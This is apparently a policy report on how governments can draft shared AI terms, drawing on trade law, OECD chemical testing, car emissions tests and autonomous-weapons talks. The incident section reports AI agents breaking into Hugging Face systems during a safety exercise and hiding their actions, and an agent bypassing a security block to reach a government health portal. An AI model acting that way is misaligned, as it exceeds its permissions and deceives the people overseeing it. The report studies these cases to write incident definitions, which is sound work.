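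Part of the difficulty was that the international standard on AI risk management and the Act define risk differently. The drafters could not simply adopt the standard, because it deals with risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission's request also did not cover the most capable general-purpose models. For those, companies can rely on a July 2025 code of practice until a European standard exists. A test method agreed elsewhere could still influence that standard.

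### How trade law can give a standard weight

A company that ignores an ISO standard breaks no law unless a government has written the standard into one. But under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member government that makes a mandatory rule for products must use the relevant international standard as a basis if one exists or is nearly complete. The government is exempt if the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or national security. Under Article 2.5, a rule that pursues such an aim and follows the standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

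In 2002, Peru used Article 2.4 to win a WTO dispute over the name "sardines". The European Community allowed the name for only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*. An international food standard also allowed it for related species if sellers added a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the standard counted whether or not it had been adopted by consensus, and that the Community should have based its regulation on it. Delegates who agree on a definition in a technical committee should therefore assume that a trade lawyer may use it later.

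The choice of forum also affects whether a definition counts as an international standard. In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe labels on tuna, the Appellate Body refused to treat a definition from a fisheries agreement as an international standard because new countries could join that agreement only by invitation. The evaluation network also controls its own membership, so its guidance would probably be rejected for the same reason. A standard from SC 42 would have a much better chance of qualifying.

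Even so, Article 2.4 has limited force on AI. It applies only once a government decides to regulate, so it would not oblige the United States to adopt any limits. It covers goods, but a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service. A government could also invoke national security. The Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the result by appealing.

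### Chemical tests that travel

The OECD's chemicals system is the clearest example of governments agreeing on tests while each making its own decisions. In the 1970s some governments discovered that laboratories had given them fraudulent safety studies, according to the OECD (2015). Companies complained that regulators in different countries might make them repeat the same test in slightly different ways.

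The expert group based its principles of good laboratory practice on rules that the American Food and Drug Administration had published in 1976. The principles cover how a laboratory plans a study, records its data and keeps its files, so that an inspector can trace a result years later. Other specialists wrote guidelines for the individual tests. In 1981 the OECD's governing council adopted the Mutual Acceptance of Data decision. Its binding part requires each member to accept data that a laboratory in another member country produced under the guidelines and principles, as OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data* explains. A second part only recommends that countries use the guidelines and principles in their own testing.

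Acceptance means only that a government cannot ask the company to repeat a qualifying study. The government can still interpret the results differently from its neighbours, ask for other tests if it needs more information, or ban the product.

The governments were also further apart on which tests to require. European law required a basic set of tests before a new chemical went on sale, but American law did not. The OECD had made its agreement on the easier matter binding. Its 1982 agreement on a minimum set of data was only a recommendation, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*.

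Trust in foreign laboratories took longer to establish. A 1989 decision required governments to inspect laboratories and audit their studies. Inspectors from other countries now evaluate each national inspection programme about every ten years. According to the OECD, a study qualifies only if its laboratory has been inspected under a programme that has passed this evaluation. If a government rejects a qualifying study, the company can report the rejection to OECD staff.

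In 1997 the OECD opened the system to non-members. When Thailand joined in 2020, 44 countries took part, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Thailand joins OECD agreement on mutual acceptance of chemical safety data* (2020). The choice of forum also protected the agreement when Britain left the EU. Britain had accepted its obligations as an OECD member, so leaving did not affect them, according to the British regulator MHRA's *Being signed up to the OECD mutual acceptance of data agreement* (2019).

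The OECD estimates that its chemicals programme, which includes some work beyond this system, saves governments and industry a net EUR 309 million a year. Most of that comes from pesticides. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* counted 11 new pesticides a year, each costing EUR 21.5 million to test, or EUR 236.5 million in all. It assumed that companies sell each one in 3.5 regions of the world on average, and that without the programme each further region would reject 35 per cent of the data. The repeated tests would then cost

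236.5 × 2.5 × 0.35 = EUR 206.9 million a year,

which is about two-thirds of the estimated savings before costs. The 35 per cent comes from a survey of companies about a world without the programme, which nobody can observe. If the true share were half as large, so would be the saving on pesticides. The OECD put the costs at EUR 8.4 million, but this covers its staff and meetings and leaves out what governments spend on inspecting laboratories. The programme very probably pays for itself, though by how much is uncertain.

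Governments A and B could copy the structure. Each would accept the other's cyber test results if its own inspectors had watched the other's laboratory at work, and each would decide for itself what a score of 40 per cent meant. The inspections would be harder to agree on than in chemistry, because a laboratory that tests an advanced model may hold secrets that a rival wants. Chemical companies also wanted the system because they sell the same products in many countries. But American and Chinese AI developers have less to gain from each other's markets, and chip controls and suspicion may keep it that way.

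### A common car test and what happened on the road

Governments have also agreed on how to test cars while setting their own limits. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the same vehicle regulation recognise each other's approvals. The United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, stayed out. It did join a 1998 agreement, as did China, the EU and Japan, under which the parties adopt global technical regulations by consensus. A party that votes for a regulation must start its domestic process for adopting it, but may decide not to adopt it.

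In 2014 the parties used the 1998 agreement to adopt a laboratory test of emissions and fuel consumption, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). It specifies, for example, the speeds at which the car must run on rollers and how testers set its weight. It contains no emission limits, so the EU could keep its carbon dioxide targets while the United States kept its own limits and its own test.

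Europe needed a new procedure because the old one's results no longer matched how cars performed on the road. The old test involved only about 11 kilometres of gentle driving and left manufacturers much freedom in preparing the car. EU targets depended on the official results, so a manufacturer could get closer to them by preparing its cars to do well in the test as well as by improving its engines. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, tracked the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption each year. In its 2017 update, new cars used 42 per cent more fuel on the road than in the official test, and the gap had more than quadrupled since 2001, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*.

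The EU began requiring the new test for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. The ICCT expected the test to halve the gap. But one of its researchers, Peter Mock, warned that new loopholes could let the gap grow again, and called for road tests and a legal limit on the gap, as CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported.

He was right on both counts. Among German cars registered in 2018, the gap was 33 per cent under the old test and 8 per cent under the new one (newmobility.news, *ICCT*, 2024). By 2022 the gap under the new test had reached 14.1 per cent, based on the fuel records of more than 160,000 cars (Russel, *CO2 emissions from cars in the EU 14% higher than manufacturers claim*, 2024). The 8 per cent figure is less certain, because an earlier ICCT paper put the 2018 gap under the new test at about 14 per cent.

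According to the ICCT, official car emissions fell by 7.3 per cent between 2018 and 2022, but emissions on the road fell by only 2.3 per cent, so about two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road. For example, if a car had an official value of 100 grams per kilometre in 2018 and a real one of 108, its 2022 successor would have an official value of 92.7 and a real one of 105.5. The gap between the official and real values would have grown from 8 per cent to about 14 per cent.

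Other data are also mixed. The European Commission found gaps of 23.7 per cent for petrol cars and 18.1 per cent for diesels registered in 2021, but still concluded that the new test had roughly halved the difference, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real life conditions*. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* found that plug-in hybrids emitted about five times their official value in 2023, mainly because the test greatly overestimated how much people drive them on electricity. TNO (2023), a Dutch research institute, found that the new test predicts an individual car's emissions less well than the old one did. A test can therefore become more accurate on average but less reliable for comparing two cars, which is a problem for anyone who uses the results to choose between them.

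An AI test would face the same pressure as soon as a government attached a threshold to it. Developers would learn what raises scores, and scores could improve while the models' behaviour in use did not. The ICCT noticed the drift because drivers had recorded their fuel use. The EU now collects such data itself and compares them with the laboratory results, under rules that its environment agency, the EEA, describes. Governments A and B should likewise agree at the start what they will compare their test with and when they will revise it.

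### Who gets to write the standard

In *Setting International Standards* (2003), the political scientists Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe raised a more basic objection to leaving such matters to standards bodies. They argued that engineers do not simply find the best technical answer. Countries whose practices differ from the standard must pay to switch, so each wants its own practice to become the standard. No state can force the others to accept its version in ISO and IEC, and those who hear of a proposal early and arrive with an agreed position gain influence. Mattli and Büthe found that European companies did this better than American ones because Europe had a single, orderly system of national bodies, while hundreds of American organisations competed to write standards and coordinated poorly.

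The AI committee is open to the same criticism, although the winners may differ. The United States now holds the secretariat, and NIST's drafts are an attempt to get its proposals in early. China can coordinate its companies and experts through the state. Countries with few specialists are worse off, and only two of the 25 members the parent committee lists, Nigeria and South Africa, are African. Safety researchers and the public may have no representatives.

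One reply is that the alternatives can be worse for weaker countries. A small country has a vote and a right to a response in ISO, but it has neither in a US-China dialogue, nor in the evaluation network unless it is a member. If nobody writes a standard, the biggest companies' practice may become the rule, much as stronger states prevailed in Krasner's study of broadcasting. An early advantage may also not last, because ISO and IEC must review a new standard within five years.

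The chemicals system partly supports this reply. The United States supplied the first draft and led the expert group, but companies in the other countries also gained from testing only once. India and Brazil later joined on terms they had not written. Joining late put them at some disadvantage, because a country that wants to join must first accept the members' data while the members need not accept its data.

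China, a large chemical producer, has not become a full participant. A country with a big enough market can decline to join a system that others designed, which makes the system less useful to everyone. The reply to Mattli and Büthe is therefore strongest for countries that need access to the others' markets, and China is in a much stronger position on AI than those countries. If a test is meant to cover Chinese models, Chinese experts should help write the first draft. They can already do so in SC 42, but not in the evaluation network.

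## Drafting shared definitions

The United States and China have agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents without saying publicly what counts as one. Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of "serious incidents" on 10 November 2026, but *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (Reuters, 2026) quoted no definition. After the presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Rediff, 2026), which leaves open which actions are major.

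Chinese negotiators had wanted to begin with definitions. In October, an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV set out their aims for the November talks, as United Daily News reported in *11月AI對話…中美推風險通報機制 置更廣泛交流框架中* (2026). They wanted to agree on what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control, and then on which incidents each side must report, how soon and with what information. According to the account, the two sides could not coordinate on anything later if they could not agree on what a major risk was.

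### Common terms in place of a red line

Liu Chong made a fuller case for this order of work on 28 September. He heads a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research body linked to China's Ministry of State Security. He argued that AI changes too fast to draw a fixed line between safe and unsafe systems. He said the two countries should instead track how the risks change and match each level of risk with a level of response, according to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese account based on a report in the South China Morning Post.

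To do that, governments, companies and researchers in both countries would need to mean the same things by the same words. Liu's examples were what makes a model's autonomy dangerous, when its behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to adopt the other's policies or hand over model parameters and core technology. He hoped for a minimal framework that would keep working even if the technological competition worsened.

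Liu is right that a fixed line would quickly become outdated. But of his three examples, the governments could plausibly define only "security incident" on its own, since the other two amount to a threshold and a duty. Liu would also require more of the American side. He wants American companies to disclose more because the developers of most advanced American models keep their code private, which makes the models hard for outsiders to assess.

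Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which the two governments first exchange limited information about incidents that worry them, some of it already public, and leave detailed disclosure rules for later (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). On this view, a definition written before anyone has discussed a case is likely to be poor. Huw Roberts, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Lianhe Zaobao that a hotline would be easier to set up, but that agreeing on what counts as AI "loss of control" would be the more important advance (*既要防失控又不愿落后 中美AI安全治理各走各路？*). These positions are compatible if the drafters work from public incidents, since they can then compare cases and improve the wording at the same time.

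### Choosing a term and stating its purpose

Drafters can work in seven steps: choose terms by how they will be used, state the purpose, write an operational definition, test it on borderline cases, pair the language versions, mark what is left open, and set a review date. The example here is the term "serious AI incident", defined for a channel between two governments.

Drafters can choose which terms to define by first writing the sentence that an official will have to act on. For the incident channel, it might be: "If a serious AI incident occurs, the government of the state where the operator is based informs the other within 24 hours." Two officials could read "serious AI incident", "operator" and "informs" differently, so those terms need definitions. "Superintelligence" does not appear in the sentence, so the drafters don't have to settle what it means. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University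 gave similar advice in September, when the United States proposed a notification mechanism at trade talks in New York. He said the two sides should first define what they would notify each other about and through whom, according to Phoenix's *中美经贸磋商新增AI议题，清华学者：AI管控须坚持对等原则* (2026).

Next the drafters write down what the term is for. "Serious AI incident" could serve at least two purposes. One is to stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote, in a passage quoted by The Straits Times, that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that nobody had ordered it. The other purpose comes from the Chinese negotiators, who also want the channel to build up a record of cases so that both sides can learn how the risks develop.

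These purposes require different definitions. To prevent a misunderstanding, officials need to hear about a few events within hours. To learn from accidents, they need to collect many events, including near misses, but can wait months for a careful account of each. A single definition for both will either send the duty officer too many reports or give researchers too few. Using two terms is better, and the example below is meant only to prevent misunderstandings.

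A written purpose also helps drafters decide what to leave out. When describing possible incidents, Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, according to VOA. A government will not report an attack it ordered, so the drafters can leave out attacks by the two governments, but they still have to decide whether to include attacks by criminals.

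### Writing an operational definition

An operational definition names things that an observer can check. "An AI system escapes human control" is not operational, because two honest engineers can look at the same records and disagree about whether it happened. "An AI system enters a computer system that it has no permission to use" is much closer, because the owner knows who has permission and the system's logs may show who entered.

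In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026), the commentator Zheng Youde separated what has been observed, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, from estimates of how likely it is to happen again and how much damage it would do, and from policy choices such as pausing research. To keep judgements out of the wording, a definition of an incident should contain only what has been observed. Zheng noted that China's latest AI safety framework already lists several behaviours as risks, including obtaining resources without authorisation and deceiving evaluators. Obtaining resources is fairly easy to observe, but deception is harder because someone has to infer it.

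The OECD faced a similar choice in 2024, when it defined an AI "incident" as an event in which an AI system had led to harm, and a "hazard" as an event in which one could plausibly have done so. The two versions below differ partly on that point.

Under the narrow definition, a serious AI incident occurs when an AI system, without instruction from its operator, enters a computer system that it has no permission to use and that belongs to a government or an essential service in another state.

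Under the broad version, a serious AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or output of an AI system causes serious harm to people, property, essential services or national security, or could have done so if nobody had intervened.

### Testing the wording on borderline cases

The press reported three events in 2026 that make good tests of a shared definition. VOA reported that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data met a security block, entered a government health data portal anyway and obtained internal files. CCTV also relayed a CNN report that a chatbot used by an American military analyst had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material.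 American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked and found the mistake.

| Event | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave a test and enter a private company's systems | Not caught, because the company is neither a government nor, on most readings, an essential service | Arguable, because it depends on what the agents could have done with the access |
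| An agent enters a foreign government's health data portal | Caught | Arguable, because nobody has reported serious harm |
| A chatbot misidentifies a ship's cargo and forces prepare to board | Not caught, because the AI system broke into nothing | Caught, because an officer's check prevented the boarding |

The broad version gives a clear answer in only one of the three cases, although it seems to cover everything. To apply "could have caused", officials have to imagine what would have happened next, and a government that wants to keep quiet can always imagine something harmless. The narrow version gives a clear answer in all three cases, but it excludes the one that came closest to the use of force.

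That omission is hard to repair. The United States and China would each be reluctant to tell the other that its own analysts had misread a ship. A definition that requires such an admission may only create a duty that both governments ignore. They could discuss military errors through a separate military channel.

The cases also expose faults in the narrow wording. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, so someone could argue that the agents were following instructions when they broke into Hugging Face. Replacing "without instruction from its operator" with "outside the targets that its operator has approved" removes that argument. The definition also needs a list of what counts as an "essential service", because a company that supplies models to developers worldwide could claim to be one.

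The phrase "another state" raises a different problem. The health portal was Australian, and it is not obvious why Washington should have to call Beijing about it. If the drafters write "the other party" instead, neither version requires a call about an intrusion in Australia, and the narrow version covers none of the three events. That may be the right result for a channel meant to prevent a US-China misunderstanding. But the channel would then go unused for long periods, so the governments should practise with invented cases.

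Experts disagree about where to set the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This is broader than the narrow version because it includes private targets. Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. On the reported facts, none of the three events would meet Chan's standard. Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents to them, so that they would have the information to share.

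Drafters can also measure how well a definition works. Suppose Governments A and B each classify the same 20 cases without seeing the other's answers. Each calls 10 of them serious, and they agree on 16, or 80 per cent. Two officials who picked 10 cases at random would agree about half the time, so some of that agreement may be luck. Statisticians allow for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

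Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The result is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. On this scale, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Now suppose each government calls only two cases serious, with no overlap. They still agree on 16 of the 20 cases, or 80 per cent, because both call those 16 minor, but they don't agree on any serious case. Chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. Twenty cases are too few to prove that a definition is sound, but the drafters can use the four disputed ones to find which words to fix.

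### Pairing the languages

Wording that is clear in English can become ambiguous in Chinese. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, which in AI usually means preventing accidents and unintended harm, and security, which usually means protection against attackers. In the version of an English article carried by Tsinghua CISS, the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, wrote that China and the United States were beginning to agree on the importance of "AI safety and security". The centre's Chinese translation, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), uses only *anquan* in the same sentence, and a Chinese reader loses nothing. But someone translating *anquan* into English has to decide whether it means safety, security or both, and that choice can change who has to do what.

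The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, can also bring in subjects that the other side never meant to discuss. One Chinese standard for AI services lists 31 main *anquan* risks, translated in *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) as "Main Safety and Security Risks". Some of these match international concerns, but the standard puts the political security of the government first. If a joint text referred only to "*anquan* incidents", a Chinese official could in good faith include a chatbot that produced forbidden political statements, while an American official would probably have meant AI agents that escaped human control.

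English usage is also unsettled. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and a foreign reader could wonder what had changed. Nuclear experts have tried to solve the translation problem with a new pair of Chinese words. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses *anquan* for nuclear safety and *anbao* (安保) for nuclear security. But the Chinese government called the nuclear security summits of 2010 to 2016 *anquan* summits, even though *anbao* was available.

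Drafters can avoid confusion between "safety" and "security" by replacing them with "preventing harm that nobody intended" and "preventing deliberate attacks", and translating those phrases. Both teams should write their versions at the same time instead of translating a finished text. A translator who has not seen the English version should then translate the Chinese version back into English, and the teams should discuss every difference.

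"Incident" needs the same care. In its account of the September summit, CCTV described the channel as one for AI *shijian* (事件), a general word for an event or incident. Lianhe Zaobao described the earlier American proposal as a mechanism for reporting AI *shigu* (事故), which normally means an accident. Since a deliberate attack is a *shijian* but hardly a *shigu*, the translators' choice of noun could settle whether the term covers the deliberate attacks Sisson discusses before the negotiators have considered the question.

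### Marking what is open and setting a review date

Diplomats put wording they have not agreed on in square brackets so that nobody mistakes it for settled text. Drafters of a definition should do the same, and add a line on what each side wanted and why. If they leave out a disputed point without a note, each government may later claim that the omission supports its own reading.

The last step is the review date. One year is reasonable for AI, since a list of incidents written before agents could act by themselves on the internet would have missed most of what happened in 2026. The drafters should also allow an earlier review after any event that the two governments classify differently. An entry for the incident channel might then look like this:

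- **Term:** serious AI incident (严重人工智能事件).
- **Purpose:** to stop either government from mistaking an unintended intrusion for an attack.
- **Definition:** an event in which an AI system, outside the targets that its operator has approved, enters a computer system that it has no permission to use, if that system belongs to the government or a listed essential service of the other party.
- **Not covered:** attacks ordered by either government, and errors in military intelligence.
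- **Open:** whether to include intrusions by criminals, and whether companies that host AI models go on the list of essential services.
- **Review:** after 12 months, or within 30 days of an event that the parties classify differently.

The entry is longer than most glossary definitions, but a duty officer could use it at night without calling a lawyer, as intended.

### Five glossaries and the use that followed

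Governments and experts have written shared definitions before, on AI and on older technologies, with very different results.

| Text | Who wrote it | Number of terms | Use that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition of an AI system (2019, revised 2023) | Governments, with an expert group | One | American and European law and a Council of Europe treaty |
| EU-US AI terminology (2023, 2024) | Officials and experts under a joint trade and technology council | 65, then more | Little visible trace in law |
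| Nuclear powers' glossary (2015) | Five governments, led by China | A little over 200 | A joint product for a treaty review conference, then plans for a second phase |
| Russia-US cyber terminology (2011, 2014) | The EastWest Institute and Moscow State University | 20, then 40 | Reference for experts, with no adoption by either government |
| Brookings-Tsinghua AI glossary (since 2024) | Two research institutes | Six in the first batch, nine more in 2025 | Three reports from each side, with no known official use |

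The OECD's single definition has spread furthest. In 2019 its members defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The United States used nearly the same words in a law on AI research that took effect in January 2021. In November 2023, after systems that generate text and images had become common, the OECD added "content" to the list of outputs. It also allowed for implicit objectives, since a model can learn objectives from its training data that nobody wrote down. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, both from 2024, closely follow the revised wording.

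A law on AI has to say what it applies to, and lawmakers who borrowed the OECD's definition could save time and keep their rules close to those of their trading partners. But American law kept the 2019 wording while Europe adopted the 2023 revision, so their definitions differed. The definition also remained imprecise despite its wide adoption, and in February 2025 the European Commission had to publish guidelines on which kinds of software it covered.

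The EU-US terminology had government backing and covered dozens of terms, but no law or joint procedure was set to use it. The AI Act drew on the OECD for its definition of an AI system. The trade and technology council that commissioned the list held its sixth meeting in April 2024 and seems not to have met since.

The nuclear glossary suggests that rivals can complete a long list of definitions together. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States spent several years on it and published it in all four of their languages. They presented it as evidence of their cooperation at the 2015 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a diplomatic use that differs from using the definitions to decide cases. The conference still ended without an agreed final document.

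In the Russia-US project, the teams ran into a difficulty much like the one with *anquan*. The Russians usually spoke of information security, which includes the content people read and hear, while the Americans spoke of cybersecurity and meant networks and machines. The experts defined cyber terms and treated them as part of information security, which let them write common definitions without resolving the disagreement. The governments never took that step, and relations broke down over Ukraine in the year the second edition appeared.

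The Brookings and Tsinghua teams compared how each side interpreted terms and did not try to agree on common definitions. Their first six terms included "human-machine interaction" and "autonomous weapons systems", whose definition states also dispute in the Geneva weapons talks. Brookings explained in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the teams had not looked for the lowest common denominator. In Munich in February 2025, they exchanged 20 terms related to AI risk, and each side wrote its own definition of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). By June 2026, the teams had met 14 times since 2019 and each had published three reports on terms, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026).

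Definitions set side by side show where a common text would fail, so they are a good first stage for drafters who have a use in mind. But an official couldn't rely on them to decide whether to make a call. There is some sign that the talks themselves reached officials. Sun says that participants in the unofficial dialogue had discussed a notification mechanism, and the United States later proposed one to China, though it may have come up with the idea independently.

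The number of terms seems to have mattered much less than whether somebody had a document that needed them, though five cases cannot prove a rule, and the OECD's definition differs from the others in more than its length. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, an American research institute, urged the two governments to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. It would be worth pressing them to also name the procedure that would use the definition.

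### How a shared definition fails

Two governments may sign the same definition while each goes on using the word as it did before. This becomes apparent when they cite the definition but classify the same case differently, or when one of them tells its own companies that the word means something else. The difference can be deliberate. Dong Ting of Tsinghua argued in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* (2025) that countries and companies now compete internationally to define AI risk, each promoting the account that suits it. Dong nevertheless regarded the contest as a way of learning about an uncertain technology. That is reasonable while experts are comparing views, but governments running an incident channel need a shared meaning before the contest ends. As the best protection, the teams should classify the same cases separately before they announce anything.

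A definition can also be too general to decide a case. The usual sign is a word such as "major", "significant" or "appropriate" without a number, list or example to clarify it. Another sign is that officials agree on the wording quickly but then cannot say whether it covers a recent incident. Drafters often choose such words because the parties could not agree on more precise ones. In that case, they should record the disagreement as open instead of using a vague word to hide it.

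Some glossaries are clear and accurate, but a year after publication no law, test report or notification cites them, and their drafters define the same words again in their next document. To guard against this, drafters can find the official who will use a term before they start defining it, and ask which form, rule or message it will go into. If nobody can answer, they should choose another term to define.

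## When the definition is the dispute: autonomous weapons

If states ever ban or restrict lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the definition of LAWS will determine which of their own weapons the rules cover. They have argued about that definition in Geneva since 2014. In September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted a description that the United States, Russia and China did not block. Eleven weeks later, the same governments could not agree to negotiate binding rules for these weapons.

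### Narrow and broad definitions

A Chinese position paper of April 2018 defined autonomous weapons very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon had to be lethal, work without human control for the whole of its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of the target or the situation, and teach itself to do more than people expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, and the laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. China said the same month that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Under its own definition, the ban would have required it to give up almost nothing. The United Kingdom also used a narrow definition, counting only weapons capable of human-level cognition, according to the US Congressional Research Service.

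In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the record of an expert meeting in March 2016, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined autonomous weapons by two "critical functions", selecting targets and attacking them. A weapon that performs both without human intervention counts, however simple its software, so some air-defence systems that have been in service for decades qualify. The ICRC wanted states to study such weapons because experience with them could show where the limits on autonomy should lie.

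The American definition is almost as broad. According to *So just what is a killer robot*, an article on the debate, the most common definition comes from a 2012 US Defense Department directive, which calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The department could use such a broad definition because the directive does not ban these weapons. It requires testing, review, and controls that trained operators can readily understand, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

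A government that wants to keep its weapons can define banned weapons so narrowly that it owns none, or accept a broad definition and oppose any strict rule on the weapons it covers. In 2018, China took the first approach and the United States took the second. Over the next eight years, the talks moved towards the American approach.

### Principles without a definition

The expert group at first worked without a definition of LAWS, and in 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles. States affirmed in them, among other things, that the laws of war apply fully to LAWS and that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (extract in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). A government could agree to this without knowing which of its weapons counted as LAWS, because it owed the same duties for all of them.

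The group's 2023 report went a little further. States agreed that any characterisation should take account of how the technology might develop, and that they should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). That November, states told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let the experts write the parts of a treaty while allowing governments that didn't want one to take part.

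### The wording from 2024 to 2026

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised its draft, a rolling text, between sessions. The July 2024 version contained the first working characterisation, a provisional description that committed nobody to a legal definition. It covered any weapon system that, after activation, could "select and engage a target without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in Article 36, 2024). Apart from the singular "target", this is the wording the United States used in 2012, so the American delegation had little basis for calling it unreasonable. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, welcomed the wording as broadly in line with the ICRC's approach.

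Article 36 (2025) noted that the word "identify" had entered the description by November. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a LAWS as one or more weapons working with other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The extra verb could have narrowed the definition a good deal. A government might argue that its crews identify the target when they program a drone to look for tanks, so the drone performs only two of the three tasks. A sub-paragraph blocks this argument by still counting a weapon if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)".

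The word "lethal" had also long been disputed. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter by the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will, reports that China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States insisted on keeping it because it was in the group's mandate. Others feared that a government could exempt a weapon by saying that it was for destroying equipment. The December text keeps the word, but under a second sub-paragraph a system still falls within the characterisation even if it can be used only to injure people or damage objects.

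The final version is paragraph 25 of the group's report. A few hours before the adoption, In den Bosch read the group's understanding of that paragraph into the record. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole paragraph, and that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function.

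A definition based on capability covers more weapons than one based on primary function. For example, a surveillance drone that people normally steer, but that also has an automatic attack mode, would be covered only under the capability definition. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers takes the less restrictive approach, based on primary function. It bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so a laser made for measuring distance stays legal even if it can blind someone.

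In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system decides which objects in that class to attack, the characterisation still covers the system. A system confined to a group its operators have picked may therefore fall outside it. The American directive similarly treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

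Two hypothetical drones show the difference. The first circles over an area, compares the vehicles below with a stored image of a tank and attacks the first match, though its crew can call it back. The second can attack only vehicles in a column that its crew has marked, but it chooses which vehicle to attack.

| Definition | Hunting drone | Column drone | Machine that kills indiscriminately, learns by itself and cannot be stopped |
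|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Out, because the crew can stop it | Out | In |
| United States, 2012 | In | Out, because the crew selected the group | In |
| ICRC, 2016 | In | Arguable | In |
| Rolling text, July 2024 | In | Arguable | In |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | In, even though the crew set the target type | Arguable | In |
| Paragraph 25, September 2026 | In, even if the crew normally steers it | Apparently out | In |

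A real drone might be able to hunt, which puts it inside paragraph 25, but on a given day its crew may have used a software setting to restrict it to one column. Two governments could therefore classify the same drone differently and both cite the chair.

### Why a broad definition became acceptable

Russia and the United States could accept a broad characterisation of autonomous weapons because it had few consequences, as the prohibitions were elsewhere in the text. Reaching Critical Will reported that in September 2025 France had asked for the characterisation to "remain wide reaching", and that several delegations had stressed that a weapon covered by it would not automatically be prohibited.

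Those prohibitions mostly repeated existing law. The first one in the December 2025 draft covered LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate or "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law, the laws of war). That law already forbids using such weapons, autonomous or not. A government could therefore agree that its hunting drones are LAWS and still keep every drone it considers lawful.

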